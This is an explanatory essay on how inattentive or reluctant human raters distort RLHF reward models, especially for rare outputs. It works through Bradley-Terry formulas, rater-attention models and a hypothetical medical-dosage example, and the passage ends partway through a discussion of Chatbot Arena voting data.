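# Weighting human ratings of rare AI outputs when raters are inattentive

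## How does a human rating become part of a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mostly with language models, and for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a piece of advice is safe. People compare outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It then scores the far larger number of outputs that no person will read. Unusual outputs get the fewest ratings. A developer may have only a few dozen for some rare kind of answer, and some of those may come from people in a hurry. Statistics, choice modelling and machine learning offer several ways to weight, correct or discount such ratings, all of which act on the step that turns a rater's choice into a score.

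### From two outputs to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers written by people. They then show raters two or more answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, since choosing is much easier than writing an ideal answer. Each choice yields a comparison label, a record of which of two outputs is better, and the developers use these labels to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards answers that score well only because the reward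 model is wrong about them.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but they aren't independent evidence because one person produced them all in one sitting, so the number of labels can overstate how much human judgement is behind a score. When the team shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

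### The formula, and what one label does

Nearly all of this work rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning contests between pairs into scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The log odds of preferring A equal the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2.20 gives 90%. Here, "reward gap" means the difference that a careful rater's judgements would support. The difference between a reward model's scores is only an estimate of it. Comparisons don't determine absolute scores, because adding five to every score leaves every prediction the same. Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by hand, by making the contractors' demonstrations average zero.

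Training minimises a quantity called the log loss, which for one label is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all labels. Suppose the reward model currently gives A a 90% chance of winning. A label in favour of A costs 0.11, and a label in favour of B costs 2.30. The more useful number is the slope of the loss, because the slope determines how hard a label pushes on the scores. It equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The expected label for A therefore pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.1, while the surprising label for B pushes them together with a force of 0.9. (A weight w on a label multiplies this force, which changes how much the label counts but not which way it points.) Over many labels on the same kind of pair, the pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who chose A. The fit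 reproduces whatever the raters did, whether or not they were paying attention.

A reward model computes scores rather than storing one for each answer. It computes them from features, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a prompt and answer. Liu and colleagues report that the list has 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized model. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the features, and fitting the weights amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' lists. So a label on one pair shifts the scores of every output with similar features.

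This sharing makes the method workable. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with public leaderboards that rank chatbots by the same formula. One leaderboard made 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, an average of more than 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison. That is far too few to estimate a separate score for each answer, so the model has to estimate scores from the answers' features. For a common kind of output, thousands of labels on similar outputs keep the score stable. For a rare kind, there are few similar outputs, and a single careless label can change the score substantially. Statisticians call this power of a single observation its leverage.

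### Human comparisons in 2026

It is unclear how much of today's training still relies on human comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the statisticians' survey, describes the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models as unknown. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF and not very open about it. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the text used in reinforcement learning but does not identify who or what supplied the preferences. In the system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that it engages workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", according to a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that archives company policies.

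Some developers avoid collecting new human labels. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, they can reward correctness directly. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says RLHF was skipped because every training prompt had an automatic check, which removed the need for a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the signal. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using automatic verifiers for checkable tasks and training a reward model on curated preference pairs for the rest. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an existing open reward model and took only the prompts, not the human labels, from a public preference dataset. A team that borrows a reward model this way has no raters of its own to manage, but it inherits any mistakes in the labels used to train that model.

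Human comparisons are then used for the questions that have no automatic check, and usually one person decides each of them. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by one contractor each because of cost. In the earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), most comparisons also went to one labeller, although 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could check agreement. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) calls a single annotator per pair the convention. The *ResponseRank* (2025) experiments used a dataset with four annotations for every pair, but the researchers picked one at random for training to imitate typical practice. I would not put a percentage on current commercial practice, because almost nobody outside the companies can observe it.

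### Rare is not the same as out-of-distribution

From here on, a "rare output" means one of a kind that seldom appears in the rated data. An "out-of-distribution output" is one unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score it. The two categories overlap, but an output can belong to either one without the other. A question about an obscure cheese may be the only one of its kind in the dataset and still resemble thousands of other questions about food. And an output that no rater ever saw can become common later, if reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce it.

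Weighting changes how much existing ratings count, so it can directly raise or lower the influence of twenty ratings of a rare output. If no one has rated an output or anything similar to it, the reward model extrapolates its score from common outputs alone. Reweighting can change that score only indirectly, through the ratings of other outputs.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested how well a popular open reward model predicts human preferences outside its training distribution. They used 100 pairs of answers from the four datasets behind its training and 50 pairs from two other datasets. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates was 0.734 on the familiar datasets and 0.377 on the unfamiliar ones. The drop is large, but the test was small, with 25 pairs per dataset, and correlations on the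 familiar datasets ranged from 0.468 to 0.974. One unfamiliar dataset had a correlation of 0.472, about the same as the worst familiar one. Within the unfamiliar datasets, the correlation was 0.251 for prompts with several acceptable answers and 0.694 for prompts with one, though the second figure comes from only ten pairs. Some of the drop may therefore be due to harder questions.

More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the trained language model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. This suggests that a system can apply much of what it learns from common cases to rare ones, although the evidence is about the language model rather than the reward model's scores.

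### Four things that can go wrong with a rater

The Bradley-Terry model allows for human error, but only of a particular kind. Sun and colleagues show that the model follows if each rater perceives the true value of each answer plus some personal bias, and the difference between the two biases is drawn at random from the same bell-like curve, centred on zero, for every pair. Such errors cancel out given enough labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the usual methods assume a stable preference underneath the noise, while the available datasets typically record the prompt, the answers and the choice, but nothing about the rater's condition. Preferences may not be stable, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports frequent conflicts between the scores that one person gives to similar prompts.

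At least four different conditions can hide behind a bad or missing label.

*Answering at random.* The rater has not examined the pair and picks either answer with equal probability. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built this into their reward model. Their contractors compared video clips of one or two seconds and took three to five seconds over the average answer, and the researchers assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was a coin flip. Their reason was that people make some errors at a constant rate, however obvious the right choice. If a is the attention rate, the probability that a rater actually evaluates a given pair before answering, then this coin-flip model of inattention is

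P(A preferred to B) = a × σ(reward gap) + (1 − a) × 0.5.

With a at 0.9, no answer can win more than 95% of the time, no matter how good it is. With a at 0.4, the ceiling is 70%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a version that estimates the coin-flip rate from the data, and notes that Christiano and colleagues never explained where their 10% came from. Both versions use one coin-flip rate for the whole dataset. If people skim unusual pairs more than ordinary ones, that rate will be too low for the unusual pairs.

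A rater who answers by default leans towards a feature visible at a glance, without evaluating the pair. For example, the rater may favour the answer that is longer, more fluent or on the left. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that labellers may favour length because it looks helpful, and confidence even when the answer is wrong. Lambert adds that an answer's opening words can have an outsized effect. The formula then multiplies the inattentive share by a number other than 0.5, and these errors do not cancel.

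Raters can sometimes decline to choose. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. The InstructGPT contractors could skip inputs where the task was very unclear. Honest refusals reduce the number of labels, and the missing ones are probably for the strangest material. Some interfaces don't allow a neutral answer. In his 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert points to the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work, which has no midpoint, so a rater with no opinion still has to favor one response.

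A conscientious rater can read both answers and still misjudge them, because they lack the expertise or time to spot an error. More attention will not help this rater much. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated raters, also distinguishes between kinds of error, with separate settings for choosing at random, flipping the intended answer by mistake, and judging short-sightedly, based on the end of a clip.

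### Twenty pairs out of a thousand

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example in which a developer collects 1,000 comparisons with one rater each. In 20 of them, one answer is safe and the other is fluent but hides a dangerous error, such as medical advice with ten times the proper dose. Raters who evaluate these pairs choose the safe answer 90% of the time and misjudge the other 10%, so the reward gap is 2.20 in favour of safety. But the attention rate on these pairs is only 0.4, so the gap the reward model learns also depends on how the other 60% of raters choose.

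Suppose 40% of raters pay attention and choose the safe answer 90% of the time. If the other 60% choose at random, the safe answer wins 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66% of choices. If they instead choose the fluent answer 80% of the time, the safe answer wins 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%.

| Raters on the 20 pairs | Safe answer wins | Log odds | Expected wins out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attentive | 90% | 2.20 | 18 |
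| 40% attentive, the rest flip a coin | 66% | 0.66 | 13.2 |
| 40% attentive, the rest mostly choose the fluent answer | 48% | −0.08 | 9.6 |

In the coin-flip variant, the reward model ranks the answers correctly but learns less than a third of the correct gap between their rewards. With only 20 labels, there is still a 4% chance that the majority is wrong, and more labels would shrink that chance towards zero. In the default variant, more labels make a wrong majority more likely. With 2,000 such pairs instead of 20, the dangerous answer would get the majority about 96% of the time.

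The usual test of a reward model, checking how often it predicts new labels, would not catch this. If the same distracted people provide those labels, a model that ranks the dangerous answer higher will agree with 52% of the labels on that pair, while a model that ranks the pair correctly will agree with 48%. The mistaken model therefore scores higher, by less than one label in the whole thousand.

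The reward model's errors then affect the language model. Under the penalised objective that Liu and colleagues describe, ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/τ), where gap is the difference between their rewards and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the reward model fits the 20 pairs exactly and τ is 1. With attentive raters, training would multiply the odds of the safe answer over the dangerous one by nine. The coin-flippers reduce that factor to about 1.9, and the raters who favour fluency reduce it to 0.92, which slightly favours the dangerous answer. If τ is 0.1, the factor of 0.92 falls to 0.45.

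A real reward model would fit the 980 other labels along with the 20 pairs. If fluent answers deserved to win most of those 980 comparisons, the extrapolated value will favour the fluent answer here too, even before anyone has rated a dangerous one. The developer has only the 20 choices as evidence, and ten or eleven votes for the safe answer would be unremarkable in either variant.

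## What do raters do when they are rushed, reluctant or shown something unusual?

The attention rate of 0.4 on the 20 dangerous pairs is invented, and direct measurements of that rate on unusual AI outputs are hard to find. Some evidence comes from people scoring chatbot answers, but much more comes from tasks with a similar structure, such as searching luggage for weapons, labelling blood cells and choosing between lotteries. These tasks are a better guide to how attention fails than to how often it fails among raters of AI outputs.

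### One person, two different scores

A person with a settled opinion of an answer should score it about the same way twice, but survey respondents are often inconsistent. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for non-attitudes in ratings of AI systems.

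Researchers used two datasets in which the same person sometimes rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same person's scores for them differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

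Both rates probably overstate how erratic people were. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts and identical answers, so some of the other differences in ratings may have been justified. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, roughly 106 of the 240 large differences came from people who rated the more harmful prompt as worse. A stricter count that allows for this gives 78 strongly inconsistent cases out of 673, or 11.6%. However, a robustness check in another appendix gives a rate of about 55% for PRISM, using the same similarity threshold but 43,933 pairs instead of 683. I would not treat any of these rates as a general estimate of rater error, because they depend so much on which pairs are counted.

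The clearest cases are 44 exact repeats in PRISM, where the same person scored the same model's answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes because they could not think of an opinion that would explain the scores. They classed 14 as constructed preferences, which are judgements people form on the spot from whatever stands out. In one of these, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like a failure to read, such as a score of 47 for a chatbot that had only repeated the question, and the last looked like real ambivalence. These are small numbers, and the classification depends on the researchers' judgement. The researchers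 also chose the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the 25 non-attitudes can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

For a reward model, it matters whether these swings cancel out. Two prompts in PluriHarms ask for the same help with reverse-engineering an app, and 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. But the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3, so the swings almost cancelled out. Two other prompts ask for the same sabotage of a nuclear reactor in different words. 24% of raters scored these more than 30 points apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording shifted scores in one direction, and hiring more raters would only have measured that shift more precisely.

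Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency is measured differently here, as the variance of a person's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance of randomly chosen sets of that person's scores. A careful rater who separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme could look inconsistent, while someone who gives every prompt in the theme 95 would look very consistent. That could account for some of the link with harm ratings.

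In a simulation with panels of five raters, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. Since verdicts changed in both cases, some of the changes may come from drawing on a narrower group of people. Nobody has established which verdicts were right, and the researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

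Ghafouri and colleagues argue that closer attention would fix only part of the problem, because inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently. They give no figures for this. Better evidence comes from a third pair of equivalent prompts, about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, where only 5% of raters gave the two prompts ratings more than 30 points apart. Two random clicks on a 100-point scale land that far apart about half the time, so at most about a tenth of raters could have been clicking at random on those prompts. But this doesn't rule out inattention on harder prompts, since a rater may read the easy questions and give up on the technical ones.

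A developer cannot easily screen for inconsistency in advance, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of it. The researchers also ran their own survey, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores to reworded prompts.

### Rare things are easy to miss

Psychologists have studied rarity directly, mostly with visual search tasks, in which a participant says whether a cluttered picture contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In the first laboratory test of this effect, Wolfe and colleagues found that participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training does not remove the effect, and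 *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it among radiologists and airport screeners.

A person comparing AI answers is also, in a sense, searching for flaws in them. In the running example, the dangerous error appears in 2% of pairs, and raters spend the rest of their time on ordinary flaws. *How did I miss that?*, a study of how radiologists overlook unexpected findings, comes closer to this situation because its participants searched for two kinds of target at once. When one kind was four times as common as the other, they missed 5% of the common kind and 37.5% of the rare kind. Rarity explains only part of this difference, because the rare kind was also harder to spot. When the two kinds were equally common, participants missed 23% of the harder kind and 9% of the other.

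In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which 96 students labelled images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy, after practice with feedback. The students knew what proportion of each block of images was cancerous. As that proportion fell, they missed a larger share of the cancerous cells and raised fewer false alarms. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them.

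Combining several opinions normally helps, and it did in most conditions. The researchers drew seven judgements per image at random and took the majority, which reduced the miss rate when cancerous cells were reasonably common. At 10%, the majority did worse than the average individual. The arithmetic is the same as for the raters who prefer the fluent answer. If each person independently has probability p of being right, a majority of three is right with probability

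p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. At a miss rate of 51.1%, a majority of seven independent people with equal ability would miss about 52.4%. The loss is small, but the developer would have paid for seven labels to get it. (The same paper describes a field experiment with remedies, which change how the labels are collected.)

The students' tendency to answer "healthy" was partly reasonable, because someone who knows that nine cells in ten are healthy should usually call a doubtful one healthy. But a developer training a detector needs to know what each image looks like, and the labels also reflect what the rater expected to see.

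It is less clear why people miss rare targets. Early work held that people become more inclined to answer "absent". *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes one version, in which the answer becomes a motor habit and people give it too quickly. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including working in pairs and slowing responses, which might be expected to help if the habit explanation is right. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. These bursts also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

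*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Its 60 participants each searched for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the task or something else. Participants were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. The study relied on self-reports and could not control whose minds wandered, so the result needs replication. Participants also took longer to answer "absent" when their minds had wandered, so a slow answer doesn't prove that a rater was paying attention.

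I think both explanations are relevant to rare AI outputs. Mind wandering lowers the attention rate, and habit determines what a distracted person answers. In a search task, the habitual answer is "absent". A comparison has no "absent" option, so the nearest equivalent is to choose the kind of response that normally wins. If fluent responses win most ordinary comparisons, a rater who expects nothing dangerous will often choose the fluent one.

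### Effort depends on the question

Even without daydreaming, people ration their effort. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, estimated how they do it from the choices of 1,224 Canadian high school students. Each student made 55 choices between two lotteries, with real rewards, which allowed the economists to estimate how much the student disliked risk. Their formula has the same form as the coin-flip model of inattention, with E in place of the attention rate, but E varies from question to question:

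E = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × benefits − b₂ × costs).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and each student has their own values of b. The benefit of thinking depends on how much the lotteries' expected payoffs differ. The effort it takes depends on the design of the task and on how many questions the student has already answered.

Students made more careless choices when the stakes were low, when the task was complex and as they grew tired. Switching from the complex design to the simpler one made the median student 30% more likely to put in enough effort. Ignoring inattention biased the estimates of risk aversion by about 50% for the median student on the complex tasks, but hardly changed them on the simpler ones.

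Random choices bias an estimate because they pull every choice share towards one half, just as the coin-flippers shrink the reward gap in the running example. A cautious student looks less cautious than they are, and a student who loves risk looks more cautious. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the person and the questions, as Belzil and Jagelka found. Asking again doesn't remove the bias, because random choices pull the new answers towards one half too.

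The 50% figure depends on the model, because the economists inferred effort from patterns in the choices rather than observing it. Choosing between lotteries is also very different from judging medical advice. For rare outputs, the more useful finding is that effort depends on how much work a choice takes and how much there is to gain. A rater who earns the same for every label gains nothing from spending five extra minutes on a baffling pair. If raters behave like these students, their attention rate will be lowest on the pairs for which the developer has the fewest labels.

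People can also attend to only part of a question. Economists who run surveys about public policy call this attribute non-attendance. For example, a respondent may compare two plans for restoring a wetland without looking at what either would cost. *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) cites a review of 32 articles in which an average of 47% of respondents attended to everything and 30% ignored the cost. The share who attended to everything ranged from 6% to 100%.

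In their own analyses, Hindsley and colleagues divided respondents into one group that weighed everything on offer and another whose choices did not respond to any of it. They put 24% of respondents in the unresponsive group in a survey about a Florida estuary, and 45% in a survey about fishing trips. In the estuary survey, allowing for that group made the estimated influence of a tax on people's choices 50% larger and lowered estimates of what people would pay for environmental improvements by 15–20%. In the fishing survey, it raised most estimates of what people would pay for a larger permitted catch.

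A rater who reads for style and skips the dosage is doing something similar. This rater may be quite consistent, and will pass any check where style alone is enough to pick the right answer. It is hard to tell from the choices alone whether a rater ignored a feature or didn't care about it. Evenly split labels have the same problem.

### Changes over a session

The students' fatigue is evidence that effort can fall during one sitting. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that sustained stress alters what people prefer. After hours of reading about abuse or self-harm, for instance, a rater might start to favour answers that give immediate, unconditional comfort over those that move on to practical help.

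This is a hypothesis, and the paper contains no data from raters. Most of the evidence it cites about psychological strain comes from content moderation, where workers review violent and abusive material. The paper contributes a way to calculate the effect of such a change. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in an altered state, and that state changes the probability of a choice by δ, the average probability shifts by f × δ. With illustrative values of 20% for f and 15 percentage points for δ, an evenly matched pair would split 53 to 47, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12.

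Raters who share working conditions might also make correlated errors. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as labels from 48 independent raters. The correlation does not change the average shift, but a developer who treats the labels as 1,000 independent opinions will be far too confident in the result. No one has measured this correlation among people who rate AI outputs.

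The paper also proposes a pilot study that would compare the emotional tone of three versions of one open model on 200 prompts. The pilot would test whether the measurements work, but it could not show that stressed raters caused any difference in tone. To test that hypothesis, researchers would need to know what each rater read, in what order, and whether their choices drifted after disturbing material. AI companies and their contractors hold most of that data.

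### Ratings that people avoid giving

There seems to be little published evidence on how often raters skip AI outputs that disturb or confuse them. The nearest evidence comes from opinion surveys. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the survey researcher Jon Krosnick, who reported that the distribution of answers changes dramatically when people can say "I don't know". The people who choose that option must therefore answer differently from everyone else when it isn't offered.

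Raters who aren't allowed to skip an item may still rate it without judging it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites press reports of content moderators under pressure to keep working while distressed. Someone in that position can stop reading and click anything, so the dataset gets a random or default rating instead of a missing one.

When raters can skip items, the damage depends on which ratings go missing. If a server loses one rating in ten at random, the developer has fewer labels but no new bias. If raters skip half of all medical questions, regardless of what ratings they would have given, the developer can restore the balance by counting each remaining medical label twice. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a rating is missing is linked to what it would have been, even after accounting for everything on record. Reluctance is likely to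 produce this pattern, because a rater often has to read an answer before finding it disturbing or too hard to judge.

Suppose that 100 raters each see a pair like the 20 dangerous ones. Forty pay attention, and half of these feel uneasy about judging medical advice and skip the pair. The other 60 don't read the pair and never skip it. Only a quarter of the remaining 80 labels come from attentive raters. The safe answer's share falls from 66% to 60% if the inattentive raters flip coins, and from 48% to 37.5% if they mostly choose the fluent answer. The developer cannot undo this by giving the 80 labels more weight, since three-quarters of that weight would go to labels from raters who didn't read the pair.

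Skipping could also help. If half of the raters who would have guessed at random skip instead, and everyone who read the pair answers, the safe answer's share rises to 73%. A skip button may improve the data or make it worse, and a developer who records only completed comparisons cannot tell which.

### Random error, default or missing data

The three classes call for different treatment, and some failures belong to more than one.

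| What the rater does | Class | What happens as labels accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 | Random error | The average settles down, but real differences look smaller |
| Reacts to wording, as with the reactor prompts | Closest to a default, because the errors share a direction | The average settles on a value that depends on the wording |
| Misses a rare flaw because flaws of that kind are seldom there | Default, often after a lapse of attention | A majority vote can become less accurate |
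| Makes little effort on a complex pair | Random error if the choice is a coin flip | The reward gap shrinks, most of all on hard pairs |
| Reads for style and ignores accuracy | Default | The reward model learns to value style |
| Prefers comforting answers when under strain | Default, if the effect exists | The shift remains, and shared conditions make it harder to measure |
| Skips a disturbing or confusing pair | Missing data, probably not at random | The gap reflects the views of those who answered |

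The same lapse can also be random on some outputs and systematic on others. *Errors in visual search* reports that misses may be almost completely random when a target is clearly visible, but that people repeatedly miss a larger share of hard-to-see targets. If one rater misses a tenfold overdose in the first line of an answer, a second may therefore have a good chance of catching it. If the overdose only becomes apparent after converting units in the fourth paragraph, most raters will probably miss it and appear confident because they agree.

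## Does an even split between raters mean indifference or inattention?

In the running example, careful readers would choose the safe answer 90% of the time, but inattentive raters who favour fluency bring its share down to 48%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those labels scores the two answers as about equally good, because it can represent an even split only as equal quality. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes pairs that are hard because the outputs are close in quality from pairs that are hard because an important difference is hidden. A developer usually can't tell from the labels alone which kind of pair they have.

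### Partial attention

The coin-flip model assumes that a rater either evaluates a pair properly or doesn't evaluate it at all. Xing's model allows for partial attention:

log odds of preferring A to B = default + β × reward gap.

The attention multiplier β sets how much of the quality gap between two answers raters respond to. If β is 1, they respond to all of it, and if β is 0, quality has no effect on their choice. The default is a tendency to choose one answer, such as the longer one, regardless of the gap.

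The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which getting information takes effort. A rater who needs twice as much effort to get the same information has half the β. The default reflects what the rater would tend to choose before looking at the pair, so someone who expects fluent answers to be better starts out leaning towards them. Xing derives the formula for a rater who puts in the optimal amount of effort, then uses it as a simplified description of real labels.

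The two models can make the same prediction for one pair and different predictions for another. In the coin-flip variant of the running example, an attention rate of 0.4 means that raters choose the safe answer 66% of the time. Xing's model predicts the same share with a β of 0.30 and no default. If the gap between the answers doubles, so that careful raters would choose the safe answer 99% of the time, the coin-flip model predicts just under its ceiling of 70%. Xing's model predicts 79%, and its prediction would approach 100% as the gap grew. A developer would need pairs with very large gaps to see which model fits better, and real raters probably behave partly like each.

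### Different gaps, identical labels

Suppose there is no default, and compare two pairs of answers. In the first, the reward gap is 0.2 and raters pay full attention, so β is 1. In the second, the gap is 2 but raters pay less attention, so β is 0.1. The log odds are 0.2 in both cases, and the better answer wins 55% of choices. With full attention, the better answer in the second pair would win 88%.

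In training with a penalty strength of 1, a correct reward model would multiply the odds of the better answer by 1.2 for the first pair and by 7.4 for the second. A reward model fitted to these labels would multiply them by 1.2 for both.

More labels of the same kind would not help, because the probability of every label depends only on the product of β and the gap. A million labels would be enough to estimate precisely that the product is 0.2, but a gap of 0.2 would fit them exactly as well as a gap of 2. Statisticians would call β and the gap non-identifiable. The coin-flip model has the same problem, since a gap of 2 with an attention rate of 13% also gives 55%. Estimating one coin-flip rate from the whole dataset solves this only if raters are as attentive on rare pairs as on common ones.

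A default makes an even split harder to interpret. The 48% in the running example fits a gap of 2.20 with either a β of 0.30 and a default of −0.74, or full attention and a default of −2.28. It also fits raters who pay full attention, have no default and slightly prefer the dangerous answer. Xing proves that, for any set of rewards and any multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. A larger reward model doesn't solve this. A prior assumption about the rewards would produce an answer, but if the assumption were wrong, the labels could not correct it.

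Low attention also reduces how much each label is worth. If the gap changes by a small amount, the log odds change by only β times as much. The statistical information that one label carries about the gap, known as Fisher information, is

information = β² × p × (1 − p),

where p is the probability of choosing A. The square appears because information depends on the squared size of the signal relative to the noise. At the same p, a label with a β of 0.1 carries a hundredth of the information of a label with a β of 1.

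With full attention and a gap of 2, a majority of three independent raters picks the better answer 96% of the time. With the same gap and a β of 0.1, a majority vote would need about 270 labels, one per rater, to reach 95%. Xing's lower bound implies that no method could guarantee 95% accuracy with fewer than 82 labels, even if the developer knew β and the size of the gap and only needed to know which answer was better. With 20 labels, the majority would be right about 59% of the time, and the vote would tie 16% of the time.

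This also complicates a common way of choosing what to rate next. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, labels are most informative when the predicted split is close to even, so it makes sense to collect more labels on those pairs. But if the split is even because raters can't see the difference, the extra labels are close to random.

### A correct majority on every pair and a wrong ranking

If β were the same for every pair, it would shrink all the gaps equally and leave the ranking intact. But variation in attention can change the ranking, even when there is no default and most raters choose correctly every time.

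Xing shows this with three outputs, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose B and C are short answers in the same format and C has an obvious mistake, so raters can easily compare them. A is a long technical answer that is hard to compare with either. The table uses one version of Xing's numbers, with equal amounts of data on each pair.

| Pair | True gap | β | Log odds | Better output wins | Fitted model predicts |
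|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% | 63% |
| B and C | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% | 65% |

The fitted scores are 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. B ranks highest, although A is better and most raters prefer A when they compare the two directly.

When every pair has the same number of labels, the Bradley-Terry model ranks outputs by their average win rate. A wins 55% of its comparisons. B wins 45% against A and 73% against C, an average of 59%. B ranks above A because raters could easily see that B was better than C.

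No set of scores could have fitted these labels exactly. Differences between scores have to add up, so if A leads B by 0.2 and B leads C by 1.0, A must lead C by 1.2, but the raters' choices imply a lead of only 0.2. The fitted scores are a compromise between the three pairs that depends on how many labels each pair has. Counting every A–B label twice would put A back in first place, but a developer would have to know that this pair needed the extra weight, and the fitted gaps would still be wrong. A developer who knew the three values of β could do better by including them in the formula. The log odds divided by β are 1 for A–B, 1 for B–C and 2 for A–C, which add up, so the fit would return the true rewards (apart from the arbitrary zero point).

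Careful raters with different tastes can cause a similar problem. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that standard training then ranks answers by their average win rate against whichever alternatives the developer sampled. They estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys and simulated comparisons between the answers. Changing how often each alternative appeared could alter the ranking for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136 of them.

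### Cycles in chatbot votes

Xing looked for log odds that don't add up in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote. Xing removed ties (31% of votes) and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

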